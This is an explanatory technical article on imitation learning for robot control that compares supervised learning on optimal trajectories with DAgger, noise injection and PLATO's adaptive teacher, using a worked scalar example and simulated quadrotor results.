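# Learning control from a sub-optimal adaptive teacher versus supervised learning on optimal trajectories

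## Who chooses the actions and who supplies the labels

Imitation learning methods train a controller, usually a neural network, to reproduce the actions of a teacher, which may be a person or a computer program. Each training example pairs a situation with the action the teacher gives for it. In *A Decade of Learning-Based Control*, Schoellig, Müller and colleagues (2026) describe the simplest version, behaviour cloning, as a supervised learning problem in which a network fits recorded pairs of states and actions.

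The usual way to collect such pairs is to let the teacher perform the task as well as it can and record what it does. Another way is to have the teacher deliberately perform the task somewhat badly and record the action that would have been best at each moment. This can yield a better controller from the same number of recorded actions. The explanation starts with the two jobs that the word "teacher" covers: choosing the actions that the machine carries out during data collection, and supplying the actions that the learner must copy.

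### A quadrotor as the example

*PLATO* (Kahn, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) trained networks to fly a simulated quadrotor, a small aircraft with four rotors, through canyons and forests. The state, x, is the vehicle's present condition, described by 13 numbers that give its position, its orientation and the rates at which both are changing. The action, u, is a set of four motor speeds. The observation, o, is the data from the on-board sensors, which includes orientation, velocities and either 30 laser distance readings or a greyscale camera image of 5 by 20 pixels. The observation holds less information than the state because, for example, it does not include the vehicle's position.

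A policy is a rule that turns a state or an observation into an action. The learner's policy, written π_θ, works from observations alone; θ stands for the adjustable weights of the network. A cost function puts a number on how badly each moment goes. For the quadrotor it adds up penalties for missing the target speed, height and orientation, for spinning, for control effort, and for coming closer to an obstacle than a set safe distance. The horizon, T, is the number of time steps in the task, and the total cost of a policy π is the expected sum over the horizon:

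J(π) = E[ c(x_1, u_1) + c(x_2, u_2) + … + c(x_T, u_T) ]

Control differs from most supervised learning because it is closed-loop, meaning that each action depends on the current state and helps determine the next one. If a quadrotor's rotors turn too slowly, the vehicle sinks and its next observation comes from a lower position, whereas an image classifier that mislabels a photograph still receives the same next photograph. Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026), in *Physical AI*, describe robotics in general this way, since a robot's actions change both its surroundings and the observations available for later decisions.

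### Optimal actions on request

Model-predictive control (MPC) chooses actions by planning. At each time step, the program uses a model of the machine to predict where various sequences of actions would lead from the current state over some future period. It searches for the sequence with the lowest predicted cost, sends only the first action to the motors, and plans again from the new state at the next step.

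The planner is useful for imitation because it calculates an action from a given state, regardless of how the machine got there. It can therefore supply optimal labels for states off the optimal path. If an engineer gives it a state in which the quadrotor is tilted sharply and half a metre from a tree, which no good pilot would have reached, the planner returns a good action from that state. A recording of a perfect flight doesn't include an action for that state.

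The planner that Kahn and colleagues used finds trajectories that are only locally optimal, meaning they are better than all nearby alternatives but not necessarily the best overall. It also needs a model of the dynamics and the full state. During training, the state might come from motion-capture cameras or an unusually accurate GPS receiver. The learner doesn't need these instruments, which is one reason to train it.

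One reason to replace a planner with a learned network is speed. De Baecke, Acerbo and colleagues (2026), in *An Integrated Architecture for Data-Efficient Real-Time Neural Imitation*, trained a network to imitate a planner that swings up a pendulum in the shortest possible time. The planner runs at 1.4 actions per second and the network at 1,000. The planner is too slow for live control, and each of its labels takes a long time to compute, so the number of labels is a natural measure of the computing time that training requires.

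### Two policies at every time step

When the quadrotor is in state x_t during data collection, the labelling policy computes the action that the learner should copy, and the program stores it with the observation o_t. The executed policy computes the action that goes to the motors. Only this action affects the flight, so the executed policy determines the next state and, over a whole flight, which states enter the data set.

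In plain supervised learning, the optimal controller π* both chooses the actions and supplies the labels, using a single calculation. Kahn and colleagues classify the alternatives by which policy fills each role. The table follows their scheme and adds noise injection.

| Scheme | Executed policy (determines the states) | Labelling policy (determines what the learner copies) |
|---|---|---|
| Plain supervised learning | Optimal controller | Optimal controller |
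| DAgger | Mixture of optimal controller and learner | Optimal controller |
| Coaching | Mixture of optimal controller and learner | Controller adapted to the learner |
| Adaptive teacher | Compromise between the optimum and the learner | Optimal controller |
| Noise injection | Optimal controller plus a disturbance | Optimal controller, undisturbed |

The adaptive teacher in PLATO is an MPC planner whose cost function includes a penalty for departing from what the learner would do at that moment. The motors execute the action that minimizes this penalized cost, while the label is the action that is optimal without the penalty. The computer therefore has to solve two planning problems at each time step, but the half-trained network never controls the vehicle.

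Noise injection is a simpler way to reach imperfect states. In *DART*, Laskey, Lee and colleagues (2017) add random errors to the supervisor's commands, which forces the supervisor to show how to recover, and train the learner on the supervisor's actions without the errors. They fit the noise to the current learner's mistakes, so this scheme can also adapt. *Diffusion-Based Approximate MPC* (2025) uses a simpler version. It executes the MPC action plus Gaussian noise, whose scale grows with the size of the action and never falls below a set minimum, and stores the optimal action in the data set.

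Coaching is the only scheme in the table that alters the labels. *Imitation Learning by Coaching* (He, Daumé and Eisner) replaces an optimal action that is hard for the learner to imitate with one that is nearly as good and easier to learn. In the original algorithm, the current learner acts alone after the first round. The table instead lists the version that Kahn and colleagues tested, which uses a mixture.

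Who controls the trajectory is also a design choice in neighbouring fields. The review *Imitation Learning for Combinatorial Optimisation* (2026) distinguishes methods where the expert determines every state visited, methods where the expert's share of control shrinks as the learner improves, and methods that call on the expert only under some condition, such as low confidence in the learner's action.

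### The DAgger loop

DAgger, short for dataset aggregation, is the scheme against which researchers most often measure the others. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2011), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, introduced it. In round i the executed policy is

π_i = β_i π* + (1 − β_i) π_θ

where π_θ is the current learner and β_i is a number between 0 and 1. The formula does not average two sets of motor speeds. It means that the expert chooses the action a fraction β_i of the time and the learner chooses it otherwise. Each round then has four steps:

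1. Run the machine for several trajectories of T steps under π_i.
2. Obtain the expert's action for every state visited, whichever policy was acting there.
3. Add these pairs to the pairs from all earlier rounds.
4. Train a new learner on the whole collection and begin the next round with it.

At the end, the engineer keeps whichever learner did best in validation.

Ross and colleagues typically set β_1 = 1, so the first round is plain supervised learning. After that, β may shrink geometrically, as p^(i−1) for some p below 1, or drop to zero at once. The abrupt drop often performed best in their experiments. Their theory requires only that the average of β over the rounds tends to zero. The expert helps choose actions early on because the first learners have seen little data and make many mistakes that later learners will not make, which wastes labels on irrelevant states. Once β reaches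 zero, the learner chooses every action and the expert only supplies labels.

In *Aero-VPA* (2026), a system for agile drone flight, each round consists of 201 simulated missions flown under a mixture of learner and expert commands. A planner labels every visited state using the true map, and training gives these examples three times the weight of ordinary demonstrations. *Decentralized Real-Time Planning for Multi-UAV Cooperative Manipulation via Imitation Learning* (2025) combines two rows of the table by increasing the learner's chance of acting from round to round and applying random external disturbances to the drones.

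*RAPTOR* (2025) trains a quadrotor controller without accumulating old data as DAgger does. After a warm-up of 10 training epochs on flights by its teachers, only the learner flies, and training uses only fresh data. Storing everything would have exceeded the available memory, but the policies also learned faster and ended up better without the old data. A method can therefore let the learner choose the states without keeping all the old data, although DAgger does both.

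### Distribution shift, compounding error and coverage

Let d_π be the distribution of states that a policy π visits, averaged over the T steps of the task. Plain supervised learning minimizes the learner's error on d_π*, the distribution of states that the optimal controller visits. After training, the learner acts alone and visits states from its own distribution. The difference between these two distributions is distribution shift, which much of the literature calls covariate shift. As Ross and colleagues point out, most statistical learning theory assumes that examples come independently from one fixed distribution, and a learner whose actions influence its later inputs violates that assumption.

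The shift can cause errors to compound over time. The learner makes a small mistake, and the quadrotor ends up slightly off the optimal path. The training data contain few examples from there, so the next action is likely to be worse and to carry the quadrotor further away. ALVINN, an early neural network for driving, drifted towards the edge of the road in this way and could not recover. *Imitation Learning of MPC with Neural Networks* (2025) describes the same mechanism in networks that imitate MPC, where the closed loop feeds faulty control back into the system and amplifies the error.

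Coverage is how well the training states represent those in which the learner needs to act correctly, not how widely they are spread. *Enhanced Imitation Learning of Model Predictive Control through Importance Weighting* (Izquierdo Gómez, López Gajardo and colleagues, 2026) concerns power converters, where engineers can sample the entire operating space evenly. This gives consistent performance throughout the space, but a very small network may then do poorly in the regions where the converter is expected to run. According to De Baecke and colleagues, raw MPC data instead cluster in regions where the optimal action hardly varies, and so contain many near-duplicates.

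The states that matter most are those the trained learner will visit, but nobody knows which these are until training is over. Laskey and colleagues call this a chicken-and-egg problem. Executing a policy biased towards the current learner's is a way to estimate these states in advance and collect labels for them.

Laskey and colleagues also split the learner's error in deployment into two parts:

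deployed error = training loss + shift

The training loss is the learner's error on the training states. The shift is the deployed error minus the training loss, so the equation is true by definition. It is useful because it separates two problems that have different remedies. Suppose the learner departs from the optimal action in 2% of the training states and in 10% of the states it meets when flying alone. The training loss is then 2 percentage points and the shift is 8. A larger network, or more labels from the same optimal flights, mainly reduces the training loss, while executing a different policy to collect the training data can reduce the shift.

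Given this split, executing a different policy should not help if the learner can represent the supervisor perfectly and has enough data, because there is then no shift to remove. Laskey and colleagues conclude that noise injection offers no improvement in this case. A different policy may also raise the training loss, because states off the optimal path may require more complicated responses, and a small network that has to fit them may fit the ordinary states less well. The change therefore helps only if it reduces the shift by more than it raises the training loss.

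### What "sub-optimal" refers to

In this setting, "sub-optimal" describes the teacher's behaviour, not its labels. Suppose the current learner tends to drift towards trees. An adaptive teacher lets the quadrotor drift a little in the same direction, but labels each of those states with the action that steers away. Training on these pairs teaches the learner to correct the drift. If a clumsy pilot drifts towards a tree and the data set records the pilot's actions as labels, more data of this kind only teach the learner to copy the pilot's mistakes more closely.

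The literature uses "suboptimal" for both situations. The "suboptimal expert labels" that De Baecke and colleagues try to repair are actions from a planner that has converged to an inferior local solution. An adaptive teacher's labels can have the same fault, since they also come from a planner, but the way the teacher flies does not cause it.

Laskey and colleagues list three drawbacks of visiting imperfect states with DAgger: providing corrections can be tedious for human supervisors, a physical robot may reach dangerous states, and repeated retraining takes computation. Adaptive teachers and noise injection leave a competent controller in charge, but an adaptive teacher requires solving a second planning problem, and noise injection requires choosing a noise level. Some labels are also more useful than others. De Baecke and colleagues matched DAgger's performance with less than half the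 training data by querying the planner only where the learner's behaviour departed from the time-optimal behaviour. A comparison of the schemes therefore has to measure how much the learner's control improves per expert label, as well as the crashes, poor performance and computing time involved in collecting those labels.

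## A one-variable calculation of what each kind of data teaches

A machine whose state is a single number is enough to show why the executed policy matters. The example here is an invented illustration and does not come from a study. At each time step the state x changes according to

x' = 1.2x + u

where u is the action and x' is the next state. Without any action the state grows by 20% per step, so the machine is unstable. The cost of each step is x², and actions are free. The optimal action is therefore

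u* = −1.2x

because it brings the next state to exactly zero. The learner's rule has the form u = −kx, and training has to find the gain k, whose correct value is 1.2. Under a learned gain the next state is (1.2 − k)x, which is smaller than x as long as k lies between 0.2 and 2.2. Outside that range, the state grows without limit.

### An optimal trajectory that never leaves zero

Suppose the optimal controller starts at x = 0. The best action is 0, so the machine stays there and every training pair is state 0 with action 0. The rule u = −1.2x fits these pairs perfectly, but so does a linear rule with any other gain, including u = 0. More labels from the same trajectory would not change this.

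In practice, the fitting method would probably pick the wrong rule. *Fitting a Linear Control Policy to Demonstrations with a Kalman Constraint* (Palan, McCauley and colleagues, 2020) adds a small penalty on large gains to the fitting error, a common precaution. With that penalty, the best fit to these data is k = 0, which gives zero training loss. The optimal rule would cancel a push of 0.01 in one step, but with k = 0 the push grows to about 2.4 in 30 steps, since 1.2³⁰ is about 237.

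In a machine with many state variables, the same gap can exist in a single direction, and *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) builds its difficult cases around such a direction. In the scalar example, the program can close the gap by adding 0.5 to the optimal action once. The next state is then 0.5 and its label is −0.6, which fits only k = 1.2.

### Twenty labels with errors

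Now let the machine start at x = 1, and let each label contain an error. Havens and Hu (2021), in *On Imitation Learning of Linear Control Policies*, regard such errors as natural in human demonstrations, because people do not act identically each time they see the same state. The recorded label at step t is

y_t = −1.2x_t + e_t

where the errors e_t are independent and normally distributed, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. They affect only the record, not the action that the machine carries out. Least squares chooses the k that minimizes the sum of (y_t + kx_t)² over the 20 labels, which gives

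k = 1.2 − Σx_t e_t / Σx_t²

The learned gain is correct on average, and its variance is 1/Σx², so Σx² measures how much information the labels give about the gain. A label at x = 0 adds nothing to this sum, and a label at x = 2 adds four times as much as one at x = 1. The typical error in a label is the same size at every x, but the optimal action is larger farther from zero, which makes it easier to distinguish from the error.

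The optimal controller visits the states 1, 0, 0 and so on, so 19 of its 20 labels are useless for estimating k. A teacher that executes u = −0.4x multiplies the state by 0.8 at each step, so it visits 1, 0.8, 0.64 and so on. If the program instead executes the optimal action plus or minus 0.5, the state starts at 1 and is then 0.5 or −0.5 at each of the other 19 steps. The labels follow the optimal rule in all three cases.

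| Executed action | Σx² over 20 steps | Standard deviation of the learned gain | Chance that the learned loop is unstable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal, −1.2x | 1.00 | 1.00 | 32% |
| Sub-optimal, −0.4x | 2.78 | 0.60 | 10% |
| Optimal, disturbed by ±0.5 | 5.75 | 0.42 | 1.6% |

The last column gives the probability that k differs from 1.2 by more than 1. An error of 1 is one standard deviation on the optimal trajectory and 2.4 standard deviations with the disturbance.

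If the record contained the second teacher's own action, −0.4x, with the same errors, the estimates would centre on 0.4. The learned loop would be unstable about 37% of the time, more often than with plain supervised learning.

Noisy labels also cause instability in larger simulated systems. Palan and colleagues tested random systems with four state variables and two actions, and found that ordinary fitting to a few demonstrations sometimes produced a controller with infinite cost. Havens and Hu found that ordinary fitting to between 5 and 50 recorded pairs often gave an unstable controller when the expert was only just stable. It failed less often when the expert was a linear-quadratic regulator, a controller that minimizes a weighted sum of squared states and actions, because that kind of expert has a guaranteed margin of stability.

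The scalar machine behaves the same way. The optimal gain of 1.2 leaves the most room for error because it is in the middle of the stable range. An expert with a gain of 0.3 is only 0.1 from the edge. Its trajectory decays slowly, so its Σx² is about 5.2, nearly as much as the disturbed controller's, but copying it still produces an unstable loop about 41% of the time. The closer an expert is to instability, the more information a learner needs to copy it safely.

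### Deriving an adaptive teacher

The action −0.4x looks arbitrary, but an adaptive teacher arrives at it by a short calculation. Let u_θ be the action that the current learner would take, and let the teacher choose the u that minimizes

(1.2x + u)² + λ(u − u_θ)²

The first term is the cost of the next state. The second is a penalty for departing from the learner, and the number λ sets its weight. Setting the derivative with respect to u to zero gives

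u = (−1.2x + λu_θ) / (1 + λ)

The teacher's action is a weighted average of the optimal action and the learner's action. The optimal action would take the machine to zero, so the teacher takes it to λ/(1 + λ) times the state the learner would have reached. Kahn and colleagues' penalty for the quadrotor also contains a squared difference between the teacher's average action and the learner's.

An untrained learner that always outputs u_θ = 0 would let the state grow to 1.2x. With λ = 2, the teacher executes −0.4x and takes the state to 0.8x, as in the second row of the table. If training then raises the learner's gain to 0.9, the learner alone would take the state to 0.3x, the teacher takes it to 0.2x, and a new run from x = 1 has a Σx² of only 1.04. As the learner improves, the teacher's behaviour approaches the optimum and each new run provides less extra information. A disturbance of fixed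 size, by contrast, keeps providing information and degrading the run however good the learner becomes.

A harmful learner can also make the teacher unstable. If u_θ = +0.6x, the learner pushes the state away from zero. With λ = 2, the two terms in the numerator cancel and the teacher applies no control, so the state grows by 20% per step and passes 38 after 20 steps. With λ = 0.5, the teacher executes −0.6x and the state shrinks to 0.6x. The teacher is stable only if λ is below 1.25 for this learner, compared with 5 for the untrained one. The labels remain optimal even in the unstable run, and its Σx² of about 3,300 would determine the gain almost exactly, but on a physical machine the run would probably end in a crash.

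The scalar teacher does not solve the problem of starting at x = 0. A learner of the form u = −kx outputs zero there, so the average of the two actions is also zero and the machine never moves. The teacher in PLATO avoids this because it samples its action from a distribution around the planned one, which adds a disturbance.

### Persistent excitation

Control engineers met the same difficulty in system identification, which estimates a model of a machine from its recorded inputs and outputs. When a good controller holds the machine steady, the recordings contain little information about how it behaves. Their condition for adequate data is persistent excitation. In *Identification and the information matrix*, Gevers, Bazanella and colleagues define a signal ψ(t) with several components as persistently exciting if the long-run average of the matrix ψ(t)ψ(t)ᵀ is positive definite. This means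 the signal must keep varying in every direction, including combinations of its components.

For a single state variable, the condition is that the average of x² stays above zero however long the recording lasts. The optimal trajectory from x = 1 does not meet it, because its Σx² is still 1 after 200 labels. The teacher that executes −0.4x does not meet it either, because its Σx² never exceeds 2.78. Only the disturbed controller does, and its Σx² reaches 50.75 after 200 labels. A teacher that is only slow to correct an error therefore provides a limited amount of information from each start, and needs new starts or outside disturbances to provide more.

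Gevers and colleagues also give the general variance formula. If the true system is among the models considered, the covariance of the estimated parameters approaches the inverse of an information matrix, up to a scaling factor. In the scalar example, that matrix is the single number Σx². Identification normally estimates the machine, while imitation estimates the expert's rule, but the calculation is the same.

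Laskey and colleagues make this connection when they motivate noise injection. Random noise that is equally strong in all directions of the control signal is one established way to achieve persistent excitation. They also compare distribution shift to an older problem, in which engineers estimate a model, optimize a controller for it, and find that the new controller takes the machine into states where it is unstable. Anderson (2005), in *Failures of Adaptive Control Theory and their Resolution*, similarly warns that an identified model is valid only for a restricted range of controllers, so a controller change computed by an adaptive algorithm may introduce instability.

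Imitation may not need excitation in every direction. Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025) argue in *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* that the learner's errors should grow slowly in the directions where injected noise barely moves the machine. With only one state variable, there are no separate directions to compare.

### The cost of the extra information

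In the scalar example, Σx² is also the total cost of the run, because each step has a cost of x². The disturbed controller provides 5.75 times as much information as the optimal one, but its total cost is also 5.75 times as high. The sub-optimal data is therefore more informative per label, but not per unit of cost.

Bombois, Scorletti and colleagues (2006), in *Least costly identification experiment for control*, measure the cost of an experiment by its duration, by the performance lost to the added excitation, or by a combination of the two. The disturbed run is clearly better than the optimal run when judged by duration, but no better when judged by lost performance. Six optimal runs from x = 1 would cost 6 and give a Σx² of 6, both slightly more than for one disturbed run, but they would use 120 labels instead of 20. The disturbed run is better when a planner takes most of a second to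 produce each label, and the optimal runs are better when the machine is expensive to repair.

Even the advantage per label assumes that the engineer cannot choose the starting state. If the machine could return to x = 1 before every label, 20 labels would give a Σx² of 20, and the optimal controller could run the machine throughout. Kahn and colleagues point out that such resets can be complex, slow or impossible on real equipment. A sub-optimal teacher reaches informative states without them.

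### Labels without errors

If the labels contain no errors, the single pair x = 1, u = −1.2 determines the gain exactly. The other 19 labels then add no information, whichever policy is executed, and the sub-optimal teacher has no advantage. More generally, Palan and colleagues note that for a machine with n state variables, n demonstrations are enough, with high probability, to recover an exactly linear expert. The optimal trajectory must still contain a non-zero state, so the run that starts at x = 0 still provides no information about the gain.

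Knowledge of the machine can also make up for poor data. An engineer who knows the growth factor of 1.2 can reject every gain outside the range from 0.2 to 2.2, and Havens and Hu build such a constraint into the fitting. Palan and colleagues use the stronger requirement that the learned rule be optimal for some quadratic cost on states and actions. For the scalar machine, this limits k to between about 0.37 and 1.2. In their random test systems, the constrained method never produced a controller with infinite cost. Such constraints prevent instability without changing the executed policy, but the learned gain may still be inaccurate within the permitted range.

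The example is also unusually favourable to plain supervised learning because the rule is linear. One gain applies everywhere, so a label at x = 1 also fixes the action at x = 5. For this reason, Havens and Hu expect distribution shift to matter less when the policy is linear, and they do not pursue DAgger. A neural network can perfectly fit error-free labels from the optimal path near x = 1 and still output almost anything at x = 5.

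## An adaptive teacher in simulated flight: the PLATO experiments

Kahn and colleagues designed PLATO (Policy Learning using Adaptive Trajectory Optimization) to collect labels off the optimal path while a planner still controls the motors. The experiments date from 2016 and used very small networks, but they are still useful because they compare an adaptive teacher with plain supervised learning, DAgger and coaching on the same task.

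### MPC-guided policy search

PLATO grew out of a method that some of the same researchers had published a year earlier. *Learning Deep Control Policies for Autonomous Aerial Vehicles with MPC-Guided Policy Search* (Zhang, Kahn and colleagues, 2015) builds on guided policy search, in which an optimizer finds good flights that stay fairly close to what the current network would do, and supervised learning then fits the network to those flights. As these steps repeat, the network and the optimizer's controllers become more alike.

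Earlier versions of guided policy search planned each flight in advance, so if the model of the aircraft was wrong, nothing corrected the plan in the air. Zhang and colleagues instead used MPC, which replans at every step. They trained networks in simulation to fly around a single cylinder, starting from 18 positions, and tested them in an endless forest of similar cylinders. The table gives the trained network's average flight time in the forest, in seconds.

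| Error in the planner's model | Offline plan, no replanning | MPC, simple version | MPC, full version |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 56.9 | 35.8 | 53.4 |
| Quadrotor 0.05 kg heavier than expected | 11.3 | 6.9 | 34.4 |
| 8% bias in two rotors | 60.0 | 56.1 | 95.7 |
| All parameters cut to one significant digit | Too many crashes to finish training | 20.8 | 60.5 |

In the full version, MPC also follows the states that an offline plan would visit. Each average comes from 20 flights, often with a standard deviation above 20 seconds. The difference in training crashes is clearer. With the biased rotors, the quadrotor crashed 46 times under the offline plan and never under MPC. On a second course, a hallway, it crashed 76 times under the offline plan and never under MPC. However, the simple version's network lasted longer in the hallway than the full version's, at 51.1 seconds against 28.5.

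These results support replanning during data collection, but they do not show how much adapting to the learner helps, because all three variants penalized departures from the network.

Because that penalty covered the whole planned flight, the planner had to know what the network would do in states the quadrotor had not yet reached. But the network acts on sensor readings, and the researchers had no model for predicting them. They therefore approximated the network with a linear function of the state, fitted to earlier flights from the same starting point. The approximation holds only near those flights, so the quadrotor had to return repeatedly to the same few starting positions. Kahn and colleagues give the example of a robot learning to move through a crowd, where a proper reset would require the whole crowd to walk the same paths again.

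In MPC-guided policy search, the network also copied the actions of the adapted planner, so the same policy was used for execution and labelling. That policy was a compromise between flying well and staying close to the network's current behavior. PLATO uses separate policies for execution and labelling, and it removes the need for resets.

### The PLATO algorithm

At each time step, PLATO's teacher is the controller π that minimizes

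J_t(π | x_t) + λ D_KL( π(u | x_t) ‖ π_θ(u | o_t) )

The first term is the expected cost from the present step onwards. The second is the KL divergence between the teacher's and the learner's action distributions, which measures how far one is from the other and is zero when they are equal. The weight λ sets how much agreement with the learner matters relative to flying well.

The program draws the executed action u_t from this controller. It then solves the problem again without the KL term to obtain the optimal label u*_t, stores that label with the observation o_t, and discards u_t.

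At the end of the round, the program retrains the network on all the pairs collected so far, starting from the previous round's weights. In the next round, the teacher adjusts its actions to be closer to the new network's.

The KL term covers only the current step because the planner works from the full state and the learner from sensor readings. At time t, the program can run the network on the observation o_t to obtain the learner's action. The planner can predict the state at time t + 1, but not the camera image the quadrotor would record there. The cost term covers many future steps, so the teacher can move partway towards the learner's action now and still plan to correct the consequences from the next step on. Because the KL term no longer depends on a linear approximation around repeated flights, the quadrotor can keep flying without resets.

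### How strongly the learner pulls

In PLATO both the teacher and the learner choose actions from Gaussian distributions. If the teacher has mean μ and covariance Σ, and the learner has mean μ_θ and covariance Σ_θ, the KL divergence is, up to a constant,

½ [ (μ_θ − μ)ᵀ Σ_θ⁻¹ (μ_θ − μ) + tr(Σ_θ⁻¹ Σ) + ln(|Σ_θ| / |Σ|) ]

The first term is the squared difference from the one-variable calculation, now scaled by the learner's spread. If the means differ by 0.3 in one motor command, this term adds 4.5λ to the objective when the learner's standard deviation is 0.1, but only 0.5λ when it is 0.3. The other two terms depend on the teacher's spread, and their sum is smallest when it equals the learner's.

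A quadratic penalty is convenient because PLATO's planner, iterative LQG, already approximates the cost as quadratic around a trial flight. The penalty can therefore be added to that approximation without a new method.

The quadratic form also shows when the teacher gives way. Suppose that the future cost of a single motor command u rises as ½q(u − u*)² around the optimal command u*, so that q measures how much a wrong command matters. Minimizing the sum of this cost and the penalty again gives a weighted average of the two commands, but the weights now depend on q:

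u = (q u* + w u_θ) / (q + w), where w = λ / σ_θ²

and σ_θ is the learner's standard deviation. Take w = 2 as an illustration. In open air, where q might be 2, the teacher goes halfway from the optimal command to the learner's. Close to a tree, where q might be 18, it goes only a tenth of the way. The teacher therefore imitates the learner mostly where imitation is cheap, without any change in λ. The mixture that DAgger executes has no such safeguard, since β gives the learner the controls as often beside a tree as in open air.

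The network is trained to minimize the squared difference between its mean action and the optimal one, weighted by the inverse covariance of the optimal controller. That covariance is small where a wrong action would badly hurt performance, so errors there count for more.

With λ = 0, the two planning problems are identical and PLATO becomes plain supervised learning. As λ grows without limit, the teacher's actions approach the learner's, and PLATO approaches the version of DAgger in which the learner chooses every action after the first round, which leads to crashes. Kahn and colleagues set λ by raising it from zero until the cost of the teacher's flights begins to increase.

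### The courses and the competing methods

Kahn and colleagues used two simulated courses. One was a canyon that changed direction by up to 45 degrees every half metre, so at the target speed of 6 metres per second the quadrotor could meet 12 bends a second. The other was a forest of cylindrical trees with a radius of half a metre and an average spacing of 2.5 metres, with a target speed of 2 metres per second. On each course they trained one set of networks with laser readings and another with camera images. For every method, Gaussian noise affected both the motor commands and the sensor readings.

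The networks had two hidden layers of 40 units, or about 3,400 weights with the laser and 6,200 with the camera. Each training round was two minutes of flight. For every method, the researchers trained 10 networks from different random seeds and flew each one through the course 20 times after each round, so every point on their graphs averages 200 test flights.

They compared PLATO with four methods:

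- Plain supervised learning, in which the planner flies without the KL term.
- DAgger with four schedules for β, the expert's share of control. In three of them β falls steadily from 1 to 0, and reaches 0 in the last round, halfway through training or a quarter of the way through. In the fourth it drops to 0 after the first round.
- Coaching, with the same four schedules. The labels came from PLATO's adaptive teacher.
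- MPC-guided policy search, on a separate version of the forest task with flights of fixed length and exact resets, because the method cannot train without them.

### Flight times and crashes

The main measure was the average time until the trained network, flying alone, hit an obstacle. Kahn and colleagues present it mostly as curves, and they rank the methods rather than give exact margins. PLATO's networks improved faster than the others on both courses and with both sensors, and finished better than the baselines or about level with them. Some versions of DAgger eventually reached similar flight times, but they took longer and crashed more during training. On the version of the forest with resets, PLATO's networks flew substantially longer than those from MPC-guided policy search.

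During training, PLATO's teacher crashed less than once per two-minute round on average, about as rarely as the planner without the KL term. Adapting to the learner therefore did little harm to the teacher's own flying. With DAgger and coaching, crashes became frequent once β dropped, though a carefully chosen schedule reduced them.

In one experiment the researchers moved the quadrotor from the canyon to the forest halfway through training, and changed the course again later. DAgger and coaching then crashed many times, whichever schedule they used, because their networks had trained only in the canyon and could not fly through trees. PLATO still averaged less than one crash. In the forest the network's commands scored poorly on the planner's objective, so the planner overrode them until retraining had improved the network. Kahn and colleagues consider such changes realistic. A drone exploring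 a building might reach a floor where the walls are a different colour, and its network could fail there after working perfectly on every earlier floor.

PLATO also did better than the earlier methods when the network had to follow changing speed commands of 1 to 2.5 metres per second forwards and up to 1 metre per second sideways. A fairly wide range of λ values produced good networks.

Kahn and colleagues also tested whether the learner would have done better with the planner's information. They gave a network the exact state and a local map of the distances to obstacles. It performed substantially worse than the network that used raw sensor readings, even though its inputs were sufficient for choosing good actions. They conclude that the mapping from these inputs to actions was harder to learn, but acknowledge that a more carefully designed description of the state might have worked better.

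### Limits of the comparison

Every method collected one label per time step, so comparing them at equal flight time also compares them at equal numbers of labels. On that measure, PLATO clearly beat plain supervised learning. However, PLATO solves two planning problems for each label, while plain supervised learning solves one, so the comparison does not hold computing time equal. If the planner is the bottleneck, the fair comparison is between PLATO after five rounds and plain supervised learning after ten.

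Noise in the motor commands pushed the supervised baseline slightly off the optimal path, so PLATO's advantage was over supervised learning from a mildly disturbed optimal teacher. But none of the baselines fitted the noise to the learner's mistakes, which Laskey and colleagues did in DART a year later, so the experiments cannot show whether an adaptive teacher is better than well-chosen noise.

PLATO's result against coaching is also hard to interpret, because the two methods differ in both the executed policy and the labelling policy, and the comparison does not show which difference helped.

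The experiments used one simulated vehicle on two kinds of course, and the planner had a model of the dynamics from the start. They included nothing like the 2015 tests with a biased rotor or extra mass. Kahn and colleagues also prove a theorem about how the learner's cost grows with the length of the task, but it concerns the worst case and does not predict these flight times. They named trials on physical vehicles as future work.

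### Handing control back and forth

The PLATO comparison appears to have no published replication. Many later methods for safe data collection instead let the learner fly, with an expert ready to take over. Gao and colleagues distinguish methods in which the robot requests help from those in which a person decides to intervene. They treat who controls the robot, when to request labels and how much weight to give each example as separate decisions.

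An early method of this kind, SafeDAgger, trains a second model to predict whether the learner's action will be close to the expert's, and lets the learner act only if it will. Closeness is a crude test, because a small error beside a tree can cost more than a large one in open air. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *How to Guide Your Learner*, propose a method called AdapMen that uses the cost of the error instead. Let Q*(s, a) be the total reward that would follow if the learner took action a in state s and the expert acted from then on. At each step the program computes

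D = Q*(s, expert's action) − Q*(s, learner's action)

If D exceeds a threshold p, the expert acts and the program stores that action as a label. Otherwise the learner acts and the program stores nothing.

Liu and colleagues derive this rule by asking which teaching behaviour would produce the best learner. They split the learner's shortfall into two parts. The first comes from teaching something other than the expert's behaviour, and is smallest when the teacher acts like the expert. The second comes from the learner's failure to reproduce what it was taught, and is smallest when the teacher already acts like the learner. PLATO's objective contains the same tension, but PLATO resolves it by averaging two actions, whereas AdapMen uses a switch.

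The threshold p adapts during training. Over H steps, uncorrected errors can reduce the total reward by up to pH. The learner's failure to fit the expert's corrections can reduce it by up to δεH², where δ is the fraction of steps in which the expert intervenes and ε is the learner's error rate on the stored examples. Liu and colleagues set the two amounts equal, which gives p = δεH. For a task with 1,000 steps, a reward between 0 and 1 for each step, an error rate of 1% and interventions in 5% of steps, the threshold is 0.5. If the error rate falls to 0.5% and interventions to 2%, the threshold falls to 0.1, and the expert begins to correct smaller mistakes. With p = 0, the expert in effect controls the whole run, and the method reduces to plain supervised learning.

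In a driving simulator, AdapMen's learner achieved the highest reward and success rate of the methods Liu and colleagues compared. DAgger did no better there than plain supervised learning, which Liu and colleagues attribute to driving errors the expert cannot undo. AdapMen also led in five of six Atari games. When a person replaced the computed expert in the driving task, plain supervised learning's performance fell by 75%, and AdapMen's fell by less. A method that let the person decide when to intervene was only slightly better than plain supervised learning.

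AdapMen's safety depends on how accurately Q* is estimated. If the estimate is good, an action that makes a crash unavoidable has a large D, and the expert replaces it in time. If Q* is unavailable, Liu and colleagues use the difference between the two policies' action distributions, which worked about as well in the driving task. The method still computes the expert's action at every step, including the many from which it stores nothing, so it would save little computing time with a slow planner.

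Lemmel, Kranzl and colleagues (2025), in *TubeDAgger*, avoid this extra work by using only the state to decide whether the learner or the expert acts. Before training, they run the expert many times and compute a "reach-tube", a sequence of regions that should contain the expert's state at each moment with a chosen probability. The learner flies while the state is well inside the tube. The expert takes over near the edge and keeps control until the state is some way back towards the centre. The program also injects noise while the expert is in control.

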